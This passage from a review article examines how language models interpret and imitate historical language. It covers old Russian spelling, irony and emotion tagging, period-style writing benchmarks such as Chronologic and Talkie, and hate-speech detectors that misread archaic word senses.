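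In what Levchenko calls the "modernization trap", models dropped the hard sign that used to end many Russian words, or replaced letters abolished in 1918 with their modern equivalents. This can remove a clue to which word the author meant. Before 1918, Russian spelling distinguished миръ, "peace", from міръ, "world", but modern spelling has мир for both.

Levchenko's figures suggest that full modernisation was fairly rare in the better models. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 93 percent of hard signs and 92 percent of the letter ѣ, which the 1918 reform replaced with е. OpenAI's models changed ѣ to е between 2 and 6 percent of the time. The models did worst on ї, a form that printers gradually abandoned during the eighteenth century. The best model kept only 30 percent of these, and the usual replacement was і. Levchenko counts this as modernisation, but the 1918 reform abolished і, so the result looks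 more like nineteenth-century print than present-day Russian.

Some models made the opposite mistake and inserted medieval letters that Peter's reform had removed. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about once per document on average, GPT-4.1 about once in three documents, and Claude 3.7 never. Levchenko's companion paper, *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025), reports that GPT-4o added archaic letters in 59 percent of files. The letters often appeared where a medieval scribe would have put them, so the models had evidently learned the old spelling rules but applied them to texts from the wrong century.

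Levchenko concludes that models treat old language as a single period, and that they cannot learn to do better without dates in their training data. The examples support the first claim for some models. The second claim is too strong, because Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never inserted medieval letters, and nothing indicates that their developers had dated the training text. Instructions in Russian that described the period's typeface also helped models keep the letters that belonged to the period. These instructions reduced false medieval letters by 45 percent, but that change was not statistically significant.

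The study tested letters, so it cannot show how often models misread words. It does show that errors about the past can be too archaic as well as too modern. A test that recorded only modern misreadings would therefore miss some errors, such as reading *gay* as "merry" in the gold-expedition line.

### Judging whole passages

Two studies from 2026 had models draw conclusions from old passages without pointing them to any particular word. This is closer to how historians use the models, but it makes errors harder to explain, because a wrong answer can have many causes besides a misread word.

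In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) took 200 random paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. GPT-5.5 marked each one for six emotions and for irony, and the three economic historians did the same independently. The model's average accuracy on the six emotions was 0.94, but its F1 score was 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony.

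F1 combines the share of paragraphs marked as ironic that really were ironic with the share of ironic paragraphs that the model found. It is more informative than accuracy here because most paragraphs contain no irony. If 5 paragraphs in 100 were ironic, a model that never marked any would have an accuracy of 0.95. The same model would score about 0.49 on the version of F1 used in the study, which gives equal weight to "present" and "absent". A score of 0.60 for irony is therefore not much better than never marking it.

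The low scores do not show that the age of the texts was the cause. In a separate exercise with short modern texts, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 0.50 against human emotion labels. The two exercises differ in texts, labels and scoring, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, models and people disagree about emotion in modern writing too. The researchers say they cannot prove in advance that their own labels are better than the model's. They therefore studied two of the disputed paragraphs closely and found that the model had missed historical context, misjudged the author's standpoint and struggled with the period's rhetoric. These are serious errors for a historian, but a model could make all of them even if it interpreted every word in its correct sense.

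The same researchers tried to isolate the effect of old language. They had GPT-5.4-mini rewrite 200 modern texts in the style of earlier periods, then ran an emotion classifier on the originals and the rewrites. The classifier was right on 82 percent of the originals and did steadily worse as the style became more archaic. Unlike the test on real books, this one has a modern baseline. However, the rewriting may have blurred some emotions, and a modern model imitating old prose may not use words in their old senses. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found such imitation unconvincing.

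Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, gave six models 702 quotations about the weather, mostly in German, from chronicles, newspapers and official records dated 1500 to 2000. The models scored the temperature of the month each quotation described from −3 (very cold) to 3 (very warm), relative to what was normal at that place and time. Climate historians had already scored the same months. The models included GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all less capable than the frontier models available when the study came out.

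All six models gave scores that were too cold, on average, for each century before 1800. Most of them then gave scores that were too warm for later periods. Gemini's scores were 0.33 points too low for the 1500s and 1.01 points too high for 1900–1949. Depending on the model, the error shifted towards too warm by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. This trend was statistically clear but explained only about 1 to 5 percent of the variation in the errors.

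Creanga and Dinu suspected that the models were applying present-day assumptions about climate regardless of a quotation's period. To test this, they removed four-digit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the quotations and reran four of the models. The trend hardly changed, which they take as evidence for their suspicion and against the idea that the models were recognising each quotation's era.

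That conclusion does not follow easily, because an assumption applied equally to every quotation should shift the scores by roughly the same amount in every century, but the errors changed from century to century. Something in the text must therefore have differed between periods, and the edited quotations still had their old spelling and vocabulary. Creanga and Dinu acknowledge that some short-form dates remained, and that many later quotations had the recognisable layout of a statistical report. They also note that they sampled the quotations from before and after 1900 differently, and that the older texts were harder to read.

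Creanga and Dinu raise the possibility that what people called a severe frost or a mild winter may have changed between 1550 and 1950. A model that judged those phrases by one standard throughout would make errors that varied with the date, which would be conflation in the sense used here. They leave the question to future work. One test would be to compare quotations that use such relative terms with quotations that describe physical events, such as a river freezing over. If changing word meanings caused the trend, it should be stronger in the quotations that use relative terms.

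Training a model on old text does not guarantee that it will interpret old words well. In one comparison, GHisBERT, a model trained from scratch on historical German, produced scores that had almost no correlation with the historians' scores (−0.02), even after further training on the task. A simple statistical method based on word counts reached 0.32, about the same as Gemini. By contrast, *Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better* reports that models trained on present-day Dutch did worse on Early Modern Dutch than both historical models and models trained on many languages, so the age of the training text was probably not the only factor.

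### Reports from historians

The newest models have had little systematic testing on historical language, but historians have begun to describe their experience with them. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) reports using GPT-6 Astra to identify the source of a passage in Isaac Newton's papers. Newton had freely translated it into Latin from a French alchemical text, and Breen believes that nobody had made the connection before. The model also analyzed a book that the Elizabethan scholar John Dee believed to be in the language of angels. It classified the text as almost entirely nonsense syllables, which Breen finds convincing. Breen expects historians who work with such models to make many new discoveries, and says this was not true a year earlier.

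Matching a loose Latin translation to its French source takes considerable skill with old texts, so the example is some evidence that the best models do not generally read them badly. However, it comes from one researcher's account of selected successes. A long passage on alchemy also contains many clues to its period and subject, so a model could match the two texts correctly while misunderstanding some of their words.

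Breen argues that the models do best on problems where a proposed answer can be clearly proved or disproved. Anyone can check the Newton passage by comparing the two texts. The sense of a word in an old sentence is often harder to verify, and a mistake may go unnoticed because the modern reading is fluent and plausible.

### Identifying a word's sense in a historical sentence

The most direct way to test a model is to give it an old sentence, ask what a particular word means in it, and compare the answer with an expert's. Few such tests exist, mainly because they need sentences that experts have already labelled. *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation* (Baes and Haslam, 2026) describes labelled historical data as "extremely sparse".

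One study shows how much work it can take to track the senses of a single word, even over only 40 years and in a language variety that the annotators knew well. The researchers collected 109,940 sentences containing *schizophrenia* from American news published between 1985 and 2025 to find out how often the word referred to the psychiatric condition, to a "split personality", or metaphorically to something contradictory. Two annotators labelled a sample of sentences, and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed. The two less common senses were so rare that the first sample contained too few examples, and the annotators had to label a second one.

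Embeddings of the word became more varied over the period and drifted away from those of 1985, but the proportions of its three senses stayed stable, and the psychiatric sense remained dominant throughout. Writers had begun to use the same sense in a wider range of contexts. A change in how a model represents a word is therefore not enough to show that the word's meaning has changed, or that the model has misinterpreted it.

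Even for present-day language, widely used benchmarks do not specifically measure whether a model can pick the right sense of a word in context, as *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025) notes. When researchers have tested this, the best models have done about as well as systems built for the task, but they still often get less common senses wrong.

Old senses of words are usually also rare, which makes errors on historical tests hard to interpret. If a model reads *gay* in the gold-expedition line as "homosexual", it may be unable to place the sentence in time, or it may just be choosing the most common sense, as it might with a rare technical meaning in a text from last week. To separate these causes, a test needs a comparison group of present-day sentences that use words in equally rare senses. If the model does just as badly on those, the age of the text is not the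 problem.

General-purpose models can identify the senses of Latin words with some success without special training, and fine-tuning on labelled examples improves their performance. For English, slang may be particularly useful for such tests. Aloraini (2026) introduced two benchmark datasets for words with both slang and standard meanings, one of which records the senses that words gained, lost or kept across three periods. The datasets test whether a method can detect that a word's meaning has changed, not whether it can interpret the word in a particular sentence. But a test of interpretation would also need a record of which senses were current in each period, especially for words like *gay* that gained one sense while losing another.

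## Tests of models writing from a historical point of view

Tests of a model's writing do not require sentences labelled by experts, as tests of interpretation do. A researcher can ask a model for a passage in the English of 1910 and compare it with what people published around that year.

The results are relevant to the claim about web-trained models because a model uses learned probabilities both to write and to interpret text. If mostly recent training data has skewed those probabilities towards the present, the model's prose should sound modern even when the prompt names an earlier period. Generated text therefore gives a rough idea of which period a model defaults to.

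A model's writing from a historical point of view reflects much more than word meaning. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations of blood flow. An 1888 medical textbook reads, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A present-day model wrote, "The primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation." All of the model's words existed in 1888, but "primary driver" is rare before 1960. The phrase also leaves room for other causes, which "real cause" does not. The sentences differ partly in style and partly in ideas about causation, and only the use of *driver* to mean a cause raises a question about word senses. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) comes closer to testing senses, because it has models define words such as *TikTok* as of an earlier year.

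### Continuing passages from old books

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens had models continue passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. They told GPT-4o the year of the book, gave it either one or 20 examples of period prose, and asked for at least 200 words in the same style. One passage, on photography, ended by introducing the topic of cold light. GPT-4o wrote that cold light had "revolutionized the approach to capturing images under varying light conditions", which sounds more like a modern brochure than prose of the period.

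People are not good at dating short passages, so the researchers trained another language model, RoBERTa, to estimate publication dates from American texts of 1810–2009. They then compared its estimates for real passages with its estimates for each model's continuations, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(t) log[P(t) / M(t)] + ½ Σ Q(t) log[Q(t) / M(t)]

Here P(t) is the share of real passages that the judge assigned to date t, Q(t) is the same share for the model's continuations, and M(t) is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of dates have the same distribution. If they do not overlap, it is 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with base-2 logarithms.

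GPT-4o's divergence from real prose was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with 20, so the extra examples did not help. Most of its continuations read to the judge like twenty-first-century text. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, had a divergence of 0.006. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, had a divergence of 0.002 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages from the period with their real continuations.

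The prompts contained the date and a paragraph of period prose. According to the probability argument, such strong cues should have moved almost all the weight to the right period, yet GPT-4o still wrote modern prose. It had probably learned the older style, though. The 2,000 passages used to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini are far too few to teach a model the English of a period from scratch, so the fine-tuning more likely brought out something the model had learned in pretraining. Post-training may have suppressed it, but the researchers did not test a version of the model from before post-training. If post-training is the cause, writing tests may overstate how often models misread old texts, because training a chatbot to write in a certain voice need not change how it interprets other people's writing.

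Low divergence also does not guarantee that a passage makes sense. For example, GPT-1914 continued the photography passage with the advice that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

### Why experts found plausibility hard to judge

A date estimate probably depends on coarse features of style, so it can miss a wrong fact or a modern attitude in convincing period prose. For a harder test, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens chose 250 passages from 1905–1914 on topics that people now understand differently. For example, Alsace was then part of Germany, and doctors often blamed beri-beri on a fungus instead of a poor diet. One writer from the period imagined a colourful sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere.

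The researchers wrote a question for each passage and collected answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five versions of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on these questions and passages. Each fine-tuned version answered only questions left out of its training data. Three experts each read 120 answers and decided whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have given them. They accepted 48 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 64 percent of GPT-4o's and 80 percent of the fine-tuned versions'.

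These percentages are difficult to interpret. The experts agreed 79.4 percent of the time, but they called answers plausible about twice as often as implausible, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With chance agreement of about 54 percent, kappa was 0.554, which is only moderate.

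The experts often had to look up what people knew in 1914. Attitudes were harder to judge, because the experts could not settle through research how ethnocentric an answer about a foreign country had to be before it was plausible for the time. They did not rate any real passages in this exercise, so nobody knows how many they would have rejected. The untuned models probably scored too well, because the experts did not penalize disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". Up to 20 percent of a model's answers contained such disclaimers.

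The researchers therefore ran a second test with new experts, who saw four unlabelled answers to each question and were asked to pick the one from a period source. They picked the real passage 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent, GPT-4o's 10 percent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 percent. If the fine-tuned model had been indistinguishable from a real author, the experts would have picked the two about equally often, but the difference was statistically significant. Fine-tuning made the answers more convincing, but not as convincing as real period prose.

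### A benchmark built from historical texts

*Chronologic*, published in September 2026, is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, whose correct answers come from historical texts. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, about two-thirds of them from the last 50 years of that period. Underwood and colleagues began with a random selection of library books and removed those by well-known authors. They then added less typical voices, including a formerly enslaved man's autobiography and books published in Bombay, Peking and Tokyo.

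Some questions ask for a missing clause or sentence, and others ask for a fact or a calculation. The hardest ask for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have written, or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. Each question includes a description of its context, because people in the same year disagreed with one another. One asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as a nationalist Indian historian might have answered in 1922. The real answer credits Indians. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay, so a model could choose an answer that fits the period but has the wrong point of view.

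A model that had memorised the source books could score well without being able to represent the period. To check for this, the researchers took 60 passages from 16 of the books, removed names that nobody could have guessed, and had four models fill them in. None of the 240 answers was right. In a multiple-choice version, the models' scores on a book's names did not correlate with their scores on benchmark questions about the same book (r = −0.014). This is good evidence against memorisation in those four models, but the test did not include GPT-6 Astra or the other newest models.

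### The probability of authentic answers

Researchers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to text can score the model without having it write anything. For each question, Underwood and colleagues compared the authentic answer with three to seven wrong or anachronistic ones. They took the answer with the lowest perplexity, given the question, as the model's choice and marked it correct if it was the authentic one.

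One of the models was Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained only on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also used web text to train a "modern twin" with the same design. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of several models got right.

| Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before post-training | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
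| Talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Talkie's lead over its twin is some of the best evidence that the period of the training text matters. The two models have the same design and were trained with the same amount of computation, and Talkie scored higher even though its training text was full of scanning errors. Each question had four to eight options, so random guessing would get roughly 13 to 25 percent right. The ordinary Qwen models scored below that on missing text and on writing in context because they assigned higher probability to modern-sounding wrong answers than to authentic old ones.

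This preference for modern wording does not show that the models misunderstood any words. The gap was smaller on knowledge questions, which usually have short answers that leave little room for style. Language models also wrote many of the wrong answers, and models trained on similar text may be especially likely to choose these. On the harder questions, wrong answers written by language models beat the authentic answer 55 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for passages from other real sources.

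Fine-tuning on 119 period books raised the smaller Qwen model's score on missing text from 8.6 to 36.2 percent, close to Talkie's. As with GPT-4o-mini, a small amount of old text made a large difference to a model already trained on web text.

### Writing freely

Commercial developers rarely give access to the probabilities needed for that test, so the researchers also had models write their own answers. For 520 simpler questions, an answer passed if a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found it at least as good as the authentic one. For the other 346, the researchers used a graded scale. Claude Sonnet 5 compared answers in pairs and chose the one that better fitted the historical context. The Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to chess ratings, turns such results into a strength θ for each answer:

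P(answer i beats answer j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

A second formula scores each answer by the gap between its strength and the average strength of the authentic answers. An average authentic answer gets 90 out of 100.

In one question, a US Army engineer in 1861 considers whether rifled guns will replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". The answer scored about 16, probably because an engineer in 1861 could not have been so sure how the technology would develop. It would be anachronistic even if every word in the phrase were used in its correct sense.

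The next table shows the date error, measured with a separate model trained on texts of known date. A positive number means the answers sounded too modern.

| Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Average date error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, after post-training | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
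| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period examples | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

GPT-4o again fell back on modern prose, but the newest models largely do not. GPT-6 Astra's answers sounded only four years too modern on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, so the researchers also calculated date fidelity, which takes account of the whole spread. They ranked each answer's date error among those of real passages of similar date and length, then measured how far the ranks were from an even spread:

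date fidelity = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

W is the distance of the model's answers from an even spread, and W₀ is the typical distance for samples of real prose. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 and GPT-4o scored 19.6, so the 2025 finding that prompting cannot produce period style no longer holds for the strongest models.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on only 340 examples cut its date error from 27.5 years to 2.9. This strengthens the case that the model had already learned period style but was not using it. But the same training lowered its score on missing text from 65.6 to 38.9.

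Even the best models scored about 72 on writing in context, compared with 90 for authentic answers. Their faults often come from exaggerating the past. They have characters in nineteenth-century novels say *thee* and *thou* where the real characters would not, and they make women implausibly pious. *TimeCapsule* (2026) compares the output of prompted modern models to costume drama, in which old-fashioned language covers modern assumptions. Both criticisms can be true, since a writer can overdo the old-fashioned wording and still reason in a modern way.

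The models respond to the specific context they are given, not only to a general instruction to sound old. When the researchers shuffled the context descriptions so that GPT-5.4 answered each question from the wrong point of view, its score for writing in context fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

### Why Talkie leads on one measure and loses on the other

Talkie ranked higher in the probability test partly because that test excluded the leading commercial models. But its position also changed relative to Qwen 2.5 72B, which was included in both tests. On missing text, Talkie was far ahead of Qwen in the probability test but behind it when the models had to write the answer themselves.

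A model does well on the probability test if it has learned what period writing looks like, and Talkie's training gives it many examples. To write an answer, a model must also follow instructions, work out what a gap in a paragraph requires and keep to the point. Talkie often fails at these tasks because it is small by current standards and had limited post-training. It still beat Qwen on writing in context, where style counts for more. Its seven-point lead over GPT-4o is not statistically significant, because the researchers set the threshold at 11 points.

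Training only on old text also does not teach a model to tell one old decade from another. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen asked 100 separate copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. One copy named Buchanan as the current president of the United States, and another named Hoover, who took office 72 years after him. Talkie's training text covers a long span, so when a question contains no date, the model draws on some mixture of periods, as the probability argument predicts for any undated corpus. Breen suggests that post-training on etiquette manuals and similar books shifted the chatbot towards the Victorian period.

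The strongest models can recognise period writing better than they can produce it. Underwood and colleagues took models' answers that had scored below 50 and asked the same models to choose between each answer and the authentic one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the authentic answer 71 to 84 percent of the time.

In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 was asked which two of four sentences mentioning sleeves came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s, and it identified both. One of these described a dress with "a plain square-necked waist without sleeves". The model explained that *waist* here meant a bodice and that this usage was American. This is a single example, and the prompt gave the period, but the model correctly applied an old sense of a word that is still common in another sense.

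### Modern models as judges

Using a present-day model to judge historical plausibility could reintroduce the bias being tested. If Claude's picture of 1870 is too modern, it may reward answers that are too modern in the same way. Something similar happened when Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated Talkie's answers during post-training. Levine and colleagues concede that this feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and a smaller version of the model wrote in listicles after post-training.

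*Chronologic* reduces the risk by giving the judge authentic text to compare with, so the judge does not have to rely on its own idea of the period. For the graded questions, the judge also follows a list of reasons for rejecting an answer that human researchers prepared. The style scores do not depend on Claude.

The researchers tested the judge on answers they already knew to be authentic or wrong. On the pass-or-fail questions, it accepted wrong answers 2.7 percent of the time and rejected authentic ones an estimated 4.2 percent of the time. The first figure makes the judge look somewhat more accurate than it was, because the researchers had already moved to the graded scale the questions where it most often accepted wrong answers.

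Six people split the work of ranking 90 pairs of answers to the graded questions, with two people judging each pair. They agreed with each other 66.7 percent of the time and with the automated ranking 68.9 percent of the time. The researchers deliberately included many close pairs, which lowers both figures. Because the two rates are similar, the automated ranking is about as reliable as one more human reader, but the human readers also live in the present and may make some of the same modern assumptions.

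The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, could also favour models from its own family. In the question about rifled guns, it ranked an imitation by Claude Opus 5 almost level with one of the two authentic answers. Human editors had also marked that imitation as partly acceptable, so the ranking may not be favouritism. No Anthropic model appears in the published scores, and the researchers say they would have to validate a different judge before adding one.

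Attitudes are the hardest part to check, because even authentic texts record only some of what people thought. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), Poibeau argues that historical models reflect the surviving archives, with their biases of literacy and genre, and cannot stand in for past populations. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared Talkie's moral verdicts on subjects such as married women's paid work with the oldest polls they could find. The verdicts and polls agreed in direction on five of eight questions, which is little better than chance. However, the polls date from 1936 to 1969, after Talkie's training text ends, so public opinion may have changed in the meantime.

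## Hate-speech detection and stereotypes in historical text

Hate-speech detectors classify passages by whether they attack people for their race, religion, sex or a similar trait. Historians could use them to trace prejudice through thousands of old books, but only if the detectors interpret words in the senses they had when the books were written. A detector that classifies an old word for a bundle of firewood as a slur makes the past look more hateful than it was.

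Hegde and colleagues applied modern hate-speech detectors to the 91 million sentences in Chronoberg, their collection of dated books. They had no labels from historians, so they compared the results with the valence scores they had calculated for each period. The test's reliability therefore depends on how accurate those scores are.

### How the valence scores work

A word's valence in a 50-year period is the average modern rating of the 20 rated words whose embeddings from that period are closest to its own. Each embedding is a list of 300 numbers, which a Word2Vec model learns from the five words on either side of every occurrence. If writers of a period used *homeless* and *destitute* near similar words, the two have similar embeddings.

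After aligning the five sets of embeddings, the researchers ranked the other words of each period by their similarity to *homeless*:

similarity(w, u) = (e_w · e_u) / (|e_w| × |e_u|)

Here e_w and e_u are the embeddings of the two words. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The researchers went down this ranking until they had 20 neighbours with modern human ratings, which for most words meant going through no more than 50. With only five neighbours, a few odd ones could distort the score, and with 500, most words would score close to neutral.

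| Word | 1750–1799 | 1800–1849 | 1850–1899 | 1900–1949 | 1950–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *homeless* | 0.11 | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.66 | −0.56 |
| *germs* | 0.15 | 0.26 | −0.14 | −0.55 | −0.61 |
| *heartbreak* | 0.18 | −0.60 | −0.69 | −0.74 | −0.81 |

The scores for *germs* fall most between 1850 and 1950, which makes sense because people came to accept during that time that germs cause disease. The scores for *homeless* drop all at once after the first period and then hardly change. Hegde and colleagues connect this drop with the growth of cities, but cities kept growing long after 1849.

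Another possible explanation for some of the apparent shifts is a shortage of data. *Heartbreak*, for example, is scored as mildly pleasant in the eighteenth century, which is hard to believe. In the researchers' longer list of words that turned negative, 11 have a score for 1750–1799, and all of them lie between 0.05 and 0.30. Chronoberg has relatively few books from those years, so rare words may have ended up with more or less arbitrary neighbours, whose ratings average out slightly above zero.

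Later scores also vary within the paper. An appendix gives *homeless* −0.28 for 1950–2000 instead of −0.56, and *germs* −0.68 instead of −0.61.

To score a sentence, the researchers averaged the valence of the adjectives, verbs and adverbs in each clause and kept the lowest average:

valence(sentence) = min over clauses C of [average valence of the adjectives, verbs and adverbs in C]

They left out nouns so that the many neutral words would not swamp the emotional ones. But many insults are nouns, and a slur used as a noun does not affect its sentence's score unless the software that labels parts of speech mislabels it.

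### What the detectors flagged

Before turning to old books, Hegde and colleagues tested nine detectors on HateCheck, a set of modern test sentences. Many did no better than chance. The best was a detector from Facebook built on RoBERTa, the type of model that Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens used to date passages. It caught 97 percent of the hateful sentences, and 96 percent of the sentences it flagged were hateful. Google's Perspective API was right 99 percent of the time when it flagged a sentence, but it caught only 39 percent of the hateful ones.

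In Chronoberg, the RoBERTa detector flagged 3,343,433 sentences, about 3.7 percent of the total. Perspective then gave 72 percent of these a score below 0.1 on its scale from 0 to 1. The researchers take this as a sign of many false alarms, though Perspective misses so much hate in modern text that a low score does not prove a sentence harmless. They also read samples of 100 sentences from the higher score bands, and judged 84 to be hateful in the 0.5 to 0.6 band and 99 in the 0.7 to 0.8 band. Only 5,597 sentences scored 0.7 or more.

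This many false alarms could occur even if old language played no part. A detector that does very well on a test full of hate can still be wrong about most of the sentences it flags in a collection where hate is rare. The HateCheck results imply that about 69 percent of the test sentences are hateful and that RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the harmless ones. If Chronoberg's sentences are mostly harmless, less than half that false-alarm rate would account for every flag. The rate on ordinary prose should be lower than 8 percent, because HateCheck's harmless sentences are deliberately tricky.

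### What the 59 percent measures

For each period, Hegde and colleagues counted how many of the sentences RoBERTa flagged as hateful had a positive valence score. They treated each such case as a contradiction, reasoning that a hateful sentence cannot be positive. The rate fell from 59 percent in the early periods to 50 percent in the later ones. They conclude that detectors "struggle more with contextualization of historical content".

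But this is the rate at which two automatic methods disagree, not a detector's error rate, because the valence scores are sometimes wrong. For example, the detectors correctly flagged a sentence from 1900–1949 that calls Bhutanese women "the ugliest specimens of femininity", although its valence score is 0.45, well into the positive range.

The disagreement rate D combines several quantities:

D = p × P(positive | flagged, hateful) + (1 − p) × P(positive | flagged, harmless)

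Here p is the share of flagged sentences that are hateful. D can rise because the detector raises more false alarms, because more hateful sentences wrongly get positive scores, or because the harmless sentences it flags are more cheerful. More false alarms would be detector errors, but even these could occur without a change in meaning.

The valence scores are probably least reliable in the early periods, where the disagreement is greatest, because the oldest books are furthest in time from the modern ratings. Sparse data may also have pushed the scores of negative words like *heartbreak* above zero. Either problem could give hateful sentences positive scores, which would raise the disagreement rate even if RoBERTa had made no mistake.

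The rates are also much less striking when compared with those for all Chronoberg sentences. In an average period, about 50 percent of sentences in the corpus have a valence above 0.05, and about 28 percent have one below −0.05. The rest are close to zero, so if RoBERTa had flagged sentences at random, between 50 and 72 percent of the flagged sentences would have had a positive score. Both reported rates fall within that range, so the flags and the valence scores appear to be at best weakly related.

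Modern detectors also give conflicting results. Hegde and colleagues report a mismatch of about 85 percent between RoBERTa and OpenAI's moderation tool. They also find that RoBERTa's and Perspective's estimates of how common hate was differ most for the earlier periods, a sign that old text causes particular trouble. Changed meanings could explain this, but so could old spelling or unfamiliar subject matter.

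In their introduction, they claim that classifiers often fail to identify discriminatory language in historical contexts. An analysis that starts from flagged sentences cannot test this, because it leaves out everything the detector missed. To measure how often classifiers miss such language, historians would have to label a random sample of sentences from each period, plus a sample of similar modern prose for comparison.

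### Changed senses and keyword errors

The paper's examples are more informative than its percentages because a reader can check whether any word in them has changed meaning. The table gives six sentences that Hegde and colleagues list as flagged despite a positive valence score. "RoBERTa + Perspective" means that RoBERTa flagged the sentence and Perspective confirmed it.

| Sentence | Period | Flagged by | Changed sense? |
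|---|---|---|---|
| "They carry faggots" | 1850–1899 | RoBERTa + Perspective, OpenAI | Yes, from bundles of sticks to a slur |
| "The conversation at supper was very gay." | 1750–1799 | RoBERTa + Perspective | Yes, from merry to homosexual |
| "Black should never be worn at a wedding." | 1950–2000 | RoBERTa + Perspective, OpenAI | No |
| "The black parts of them must be cut away" (opening words) | 1800–1849 | RoBERTa + Perspective | No |
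| "Religion prescribes obedience." | 1850–1899 | RoBERTa + Perspective | No |
| "Where is the woman to strew the flowers?" | Differs between tables | Differs between tables | None apparent |

"They carry faggots" is the clearest case of conflation in the study. "Faggots" almost certainly means firewood here, and no other word in the sentence could plausibly have triggered the detectors. Even in this case, the age of the text may not have caused the error, because the firewood sense still exists and a detector might well flag the same sentence in a recent post.

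The valence score for this sentence, 0.08, comes only from *carry*, because *faggots* is a noun and nouns are not counted. The score therefore does not show a better grasp of the old sense. It would have been the same if they had been carrying flowers, or if the writer had meant the slur.

A hate-speech detector that flags "Black should never be worn at a wedding" is making a keyword error. *Black* names a colour here, as it did in 1750 and still does. Detectors have probably learned to associate the word with attacks on Black people, and they could make the same mistake with a new fashion column. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026), a paper on words that have become insults, cites earlier research in which detectors relied too heavily on words for social groups and flagged harmless uses of them.

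Both tools also flagged the gold-expedition line, although its valence score is positive (0.175 in one table and 0.06 in another). The word *gay*, read as "homosexual", probably triggered the flags. The valence method gives the word a single score for 1900–1949, which presumably reflects its more common sense, "merry". The speaker meant "cheeky", so both methods appear to be wrong.

Hegde and colleagues use the flower-strewing sentence in their introduction to illustrate conflation. In their main table, RoBERTa and Perspective flag it and OpenAI's tool does not. In the appendix both flag it, but the period is listed as 1850–1899 instead of 1750–1799, and the valence as 0.05 instead of 0.14. Neither table gives a cause, so the flag is the only support for the claim about modern connotations. Changing one word at a time would be an easy way to look for the cause. If the flag disappeared when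 *man* replaced *woman*, for example, the detector would be reacting to a keyword and not to a changed sense.

The researchers' explanation of one other example does not match the result. They write that the tools misinterpret *hussy*, in the phrase "some tory hussy", by applying its modern connotation. But that connotation is more insulting than the word's original meaning, "housewife", so it should have made a flag more likely, and neither tool flagged the sentence.

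### Hiding the word from the model

HALTT is a list of 19 English words that have both harmless and derogatory senses, such as *snowflake*, *pansy* and *curry*. Franzese and colleagues created it partly because hate-speech detectors fail to keep up with new insults. They first narrowed 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive language to 2,503 words that had both offensive and neutral definitions in Wiktionary and appeared in both American newspapers from 1770–1964 and online posts from 2001–2024.

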